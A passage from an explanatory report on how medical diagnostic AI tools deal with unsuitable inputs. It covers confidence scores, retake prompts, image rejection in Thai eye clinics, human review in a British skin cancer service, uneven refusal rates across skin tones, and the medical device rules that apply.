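By design, 95% of valid inputs score 90 or more, but so does every unsuitable input that the detector misses. The detection results suggest that more than half of the recordings from the other stethoscope collection would have scored at least 90, although the lung classifier labelled only about 2% of them correctly. In such cases, showing the score is worse than showing none, because a high score suggests that the result is reliable.

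To see how people react to the score, the team recruited 192 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $3 each for a 15-minute survey. Each person saw 24 scenarios with simulated results for skin cancer, lung sounds or Parkinson's disease. Half of the scenarios included the score. The inputs were either suitable or unsuitable, and the results were either positive or negative. Participants could look at the photo, play the sound or see the motion as a graph. They rated how much they trusted the result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

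The table shows how much difference the score made, as an effect size on a scale from 0 to 1. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

| Scenarios | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.393 | 0.178 |
| Suitable input, high score | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Unsuitable input, low score | 0.317 | 0.158 |
| Positive result | 0.394 | 0.258 |
| Negative result | 0.393 | 0.100 |
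| Photo | 0.436 | 0.225 |
| Sound | 0.384 | 0.173 |
| Motion | 0.361 | 0.133 |

The score had a medium effect on trust but a small one on decisions. Of the three data types, the effects were smallest for motion, where users most need help because they can't easily check the data themselves. The effect on decisions was also weaker for negative results, which is a concern because someone who gets "no Parkinson's" from a useless recording has little other reason to try again.

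### Whether low scores lowered trust

Park and colleagues write that high scores raised trust and low scores reduced it. Their table gives the sizes of the effects but not their directions, and the sizes are hard to reconcile with that description. Opposite effects should largely cancel when combined, leaving an overall effect on trust of roughly (0.475 − 0.317)/2, or about 0.08. The published figure is 0.393, almost exactly the average of the two sizes. Willingness to decide follows the same pattern, with a published overall effect of 0.178 where cancellation would leave about 0.02.

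Park and colleagues may have reversed the ratings for unsuitable inputs before combining them, so that a fall in trust counted as a success, but they don't mention doing this. If they didn't, the figures suggest that trust rose even when the score was low, perhaps because an app that displays its uncertainty seems more honest. That would be a bad outcome, since a low score is meant as a warning. The average ratings with and without the score would show which explanation is right, but the team doesn't report them.

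The p-values are probably too optimistic as well. The team compared ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired answers and adds up the ranks. With one pair per person the sum can't exceed 18,528, and the published value for trust is 529,950. The team must therefore have counted each person's many answers as separate observations, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. There is also a slip in the description of the participants, whom the paper gives as 155 men and 67 women. That makes 222 people, not 192. (The 155 could be a misprint for 125, which would give the right total.)

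The study's design also limits its findings. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants knew the recordings weren't their own. The interface listed every model's accuracy as 90%, which kept the scenarios comparable but gave people a reason to believe any result, including one for a face photo.

Suitable inputs also always got high scores and unsuitable ones always got low scores, so the results don't show how people would react to a low score on a good photo of a mole, or to a 95 on the sound of a kitchen. A real detector will sometimes make both kinds of mistake. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random in future.

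The team also checked whether participants learned what the classifiers could read. After each data type, participants saw five examples and picked those that should get a high score. The team scored these picks with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct picks by the number of examples that were picked, should have been picked, or both. The index averaged 0.75 for photos, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for motion. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a participant who picked all five examples would get 0.60 if three of them deserved a high score.

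The study provides weak support for showing a diagnosis that the product has reason to think is meaningless. A user who submits a portrait learns no more from "vascular lesion, score 0" than from "this photo doesn't show a mole." A score is more useful for borderline inputs, such as the ISIC 2017 images, 74% of which the skin classifier still got right.

### Asking for another recording

A later study with real patients replaced the score with a request to try again. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues, 2022) describes TrueImage 2.0, which judges whether a photo of a skin problem is good enough for a doctor to use. It combines ten small models and, when it rejects a photo, gives a reason such as blur or poor lighting. The team trained it on photos that patients had sent to Stanford's dermatologists, 37.6% of which were too poor for a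 clinical decision.

They then gave 98 patients at two Stanford clinics a phone with the software and asked them to photograph the complaint that had brought them in. Patients could retake a photo as often as they liked before submitting it, so they considered every submitted photo good enough. The software either accepted the photo or gave a reason for rejecting it, and the patient could try again, up to four times in all.

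Dermatologists rated the first photo as poor for 34 of the 98 patients. The number of patients with a poor photo fell by 56%, which would leave 15. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 68%, possibly because it counts only patients who ended up with a photo the software accepted. The average patient took 1.7 photos and spent an extra 30 seconds.

That is a large gain for half a minute's work, but the study had no control group, and some patients might have done better on a second try without any advice. Clinics are also better lit than most homes, and a coordinator was there to help with the software. On the other hand, patients were given only a reason, without instructions. Vodrahalli and colleagues plan to test whether advice such as "tap to focus" would help further.

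The timing of a request for a new photo may matter a great deal. In the melanoma trial, where a nurse reviewed the photos and phoned the patients, more than half of the requests went unanswered. The Stanford patients got the request within moments, while they were still holding the phone. The two groups differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to timing alone, but an input check that runs before the user closes the app has the advantage that the user can retake the photo immediately.

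Thirteen of the 98 patients never took a photo that the software accepted. After the fourth attempt, the software stopped prompting them for another and submitted their best photo. A product that kept prompting would have left about one patient in eight unable to continue, even in a clinic with staff available.

The limit on attempts and the threshold are both partly judgements about how much effort to ask of patients. Vodrahalli and colleagues set their threshold to catch as many poor photos as possible without placing "an undue burden on patients", then adjusted it by hand for the clinic before the study began. They tested the software only on photos of skin complaints, so the results don't show how it would handle a sharp, well-lit photo of something unrelated, such as a cat.

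### Refused images in Thai eye clinics

The best-known example of the problems refusals cause comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's software to detect the disease. The country had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses normally photographed the eye and sent the image to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take up to 10 weeks. The software could give a result in under 10 minutes.

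The system's developers trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a set standard. In clinics where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. The share of patients affected could be higher, because a rejected image of one eye is enough to delay a patient. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a more recent review, gives a range of 8% to 39%, which may reflect differences between clinics.

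The rejected images were all clinical photographs of retinas, and a specialist might well have been able to read some of them. But the developers intended the software to reject such images, because a classifier that guesses from a dark image could miss a disease that causes blindness.

The clinics' rule was to refer any patient with a rejected image to a specialist. This meant going to another clinic on another day, which is hard for people who can't easily take time off work or don't have a car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed the rejected eye was healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing the image. Retakes were slow because each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

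The team changed the rule during the study. Beede, the lead researcher, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside the patients' records, and referred patients only if it seemed necessary. She says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

A later trial in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had specialists check every image as a safety measure. The trial referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients for retinal disease, poor vision or an unreadable image. The abstract combines these reasons, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because their image was unreadable.

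Leaving out refused inputs can also make a product's accuracy look better than it is. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The photographs of 200 people are unreadable, including 20 with the disease, and the software finds 72 of the other 80 cases. If the developers exclude the unreadable photographs, they can report that the software detects 90% of cases. If the clinic sends those 200 people home without a referral, it finds 72% of cases. If it refers them all to a specialist, it finds 92%, but 180 of the people it refers don't have the disease. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of software for another eye disease, finds that studies differ in how they count such images and calls for consistent reporting.

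### Passing the recording to a person

The revised rule in the Thai clinics sent rejected images to a specialist before anyone asked the patient to travel. A British skin cancer service has a similar step in its normal operation. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and Mullarkey, 2023) reports on DERM, a classifier for dermatoscope images, at two National Health Service hospitals. Several of the paper's authors worked for DERM's maker, Skin Analytics.

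People do most of the input checking at these hospitals. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes the pictures and decides whether the lesion is suitable for DERM. The exclusions cover rashes, open ulcers, lesions wider than 15 mm, lesions already biopsied, lesions under hair, tattoos or scars, and any on the palms, soles, genitals, mucous membranes or under the nails. An excluded patient stays on the urgent pathway and a hospital dermatologist looks at the images, so the patient loses only the chance of a quicker all-clear.

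This arrangement depends on having enough dermatologists. Roughly a quarter of the 14,500 cases in the two hospitals got no DERM assessment because of the exclusions or technical problems, and specialists had to look at all of those cases. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning* (2026), a paper on a skin cancer classifier that can defer to a doctor, says more generally that the threshold for deferring should depend on how many dermatologists are available, how urgent the cases are, and the consequences of each kind of error.

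Trained staff also let unsuitable inputs through. DERM's older version labelled two deposits of melanoma beneath the skin as benign, and a later review concluded that neither had been suitable for the service because the skin above them looked normal. A routine audit found a few images that staff had taken with an unapproved dermatoscope. An app's users will surely make more of these mistakes than photographers who have a written list.

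As a second safeguard against such errors, a hospital dermatologist reviewed every case that DERM proposed to discharge, and overturned between 36% and 49% of those decisions, depending on the hospital and version. The overturned cases included 12 skin cancers with the older version and none with the newer one. Thomas and colleagues argue that the service can now do without this review. Dropping the review would save specialists' time, but remove the step most likely to catch an unsuitable image that the photographer had missed and DERM had labelled harmless.

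### When refusals fall on the same people

An input check can have a normal overall rejection rate and still often reject inputs from people missing from its training data. Suppose it receives 1,000 valid photos, 950 of light skin and 50 of dark skin, and rejects 25 from each group. Its rejection rate is 5%, as its developers intended, but it has rejected half of the photos of dark skin and fewer than 3% of the photos of light skin.

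Asking these users to try again is pointless. Park and colleagues suggest that developers treat such rejections as a warning about their own training data. If the detector rejects people's photos even when they are well taken, the classifier was probably trained on too few examples like theirs, and its diagnoses for them would be doubtful anyway. The rejection is then correct, but the remedy is to add training data and, in the meantime, give these users a way to reach a doctor.

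There is little evidence on how refusal rates differ by skin tone. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared their photo checker across skin tones and found an AUROC of 0.794 for lighter skin and 0.751 for darker skin. The difference could easily be due to chance, but only 63 of the images showed darker skin, so the test could also easily have missed a real gap. Equal AUROCs wouldn't guarantee equal refusal rates, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold at which the checker refuses a photo. The later study in the clinics included nobody from the darkest of the six categories that dermatologists use for skin tone.

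Written exclusions can have the same effect without any detector. DERM's list rules out palms, soles and nails, where, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Patients excluded this way still see a hospital dermatologist, but a consumer app with the same exclusions and no link to a clinic would leave them without any assessment.

DERM may also work less well for darker skin when it does accept the image. For the two darkest skin types, it recognised 39 of 88 harmless lesions (44%) as harmless. The newer version, which assessed about two-thirds of the lesions from these patients, recognised 70% to 73% of harmless lesions overall. The numbers are small, but they suggest that more of these patients had to wait for a dermatologist to tell them nothing was wrong.

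### What existing products check

Many consumer apps check images far less than these hospitals do. In *Digital skin imaging applications, part I*, Sun, Kentley and colleagues (2022) examined 191 skin-imaging products found in early 2021, about two-thirds of them aimed at consumers. They looked for 14 features that help people take a usable picture, such as written tips, an on-screen outline and automatic blur detection. Only 57% of the products had at least one of these features, and the average was 1.1 per product.

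One of the 14 features was automatic rejection with a request for a new photo. Sun and colleagues give the example of an app that responds to a picture of a pet by explaining that the image doesn't appear to show skin. Some products had this feature, but written tips, a requirement to send several photos and two kinds of on-screen guide were all more common. Written tips were the most common, though some were only a few general phrases on a separate help page.

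The reviewers also submitted pictures that clearly weren't of skin, such as photos of a houseplant, and frequently got a "diagnosis" back with no warning. They don't name the apps or give a count, and the products may have changed since. Even so, this is direct evidence that apps on sale to the public behaved like Park and colleagues' research classifier.

Half of the 191 products sent the photos to a clinician, who would notice if one showed a houseplant instead of a lesion. The danger lies with apps that answer automatically. Sun and colleagues found that many of these carried a disclaimer saying they were educational, although they assessed the user's own lesion. Overall, 37% of the products offered no connection to a doctor or other licensed professional, so they could not refer a difficult photo to one.

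Medical products that check image quality also differ in how they handle a poor image. *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System* (2025) describes retinal screening software that can prompt for another photograph or refer the patient directly. The product in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study from Dominica, also prompts the operator to retake a poor image, but it grades every image, so an operator who ignored the prompt would still get a result. Before relying on a quality check, it is therefore worth finding out whether it can block a diagnosis or only add a warning.

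### What device rules require

Several major rules for medical devices require manufacturers to consider how people will misuse a product. This comes close to requiring them to test a diagnostic classifier with unrelated inputs, though no major rule does so explicitly.

ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the manufacturer didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Manufacturers who follow the standard have to document such misuse, estimate the risks, and verify that their measures against those risks are effective. About 2% of the photos sent to one skin app showed no skin, so a manufacturer can reasonably foresee such photos. If it relies on an input check to deal with them, it has to test the check on photos like these to show that it works.

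The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, likewise requires manufacturers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. By that logic, an instruction in the manual to photograph only moles is the weakest safeguard against a face photo.

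The regulation also requires devices that members of the public use themselves to include, where appropriate, a way to warn the user if the device has "failed to provide a valid result". A vascular lesion diagnosis for a portrait is not valid in the everyday sense. But the regulation doesn't specify whether the duty covers a device that worked normally on the wrong input, so a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't.

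The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs an outside assessment under the device rules. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, test their systems, and make them as resilient as possible to errors during use. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

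In the United States, the FDA accepts ISO 14971 as a way for manufacturers to show that they have managed a device's risks. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers what manufacturers should submit and has an appendix on testing whether people can use a device properly. Its recommendations are nonbinding, so it can't require any particular test. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance. It could be useful for an input check that the manufacturer expects to retrain as new phones and cameras appear.

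These rules apply to products with a medical purpose, and in the EU, whether a product has one depends largely on what its manufacturer says it is for. The makers of the "educational" apps in Sun and colleagues' survey may think the rules don't cover them, even though the apps give users a diagnosis.

Regulators also require manufacturers to monitor a device once it is on the market. Thomas and colleagues point out that neither the British nor the American regulator specifies which data to collect or how often. A company can therefore meet this requirement without counting the unsuitable recordings it receives or the people it turns away. Thomas and colleagues recommend that manufacturers carefully document ineligible patients and assessments that failed for technical reasons, and publish their monitoring results.
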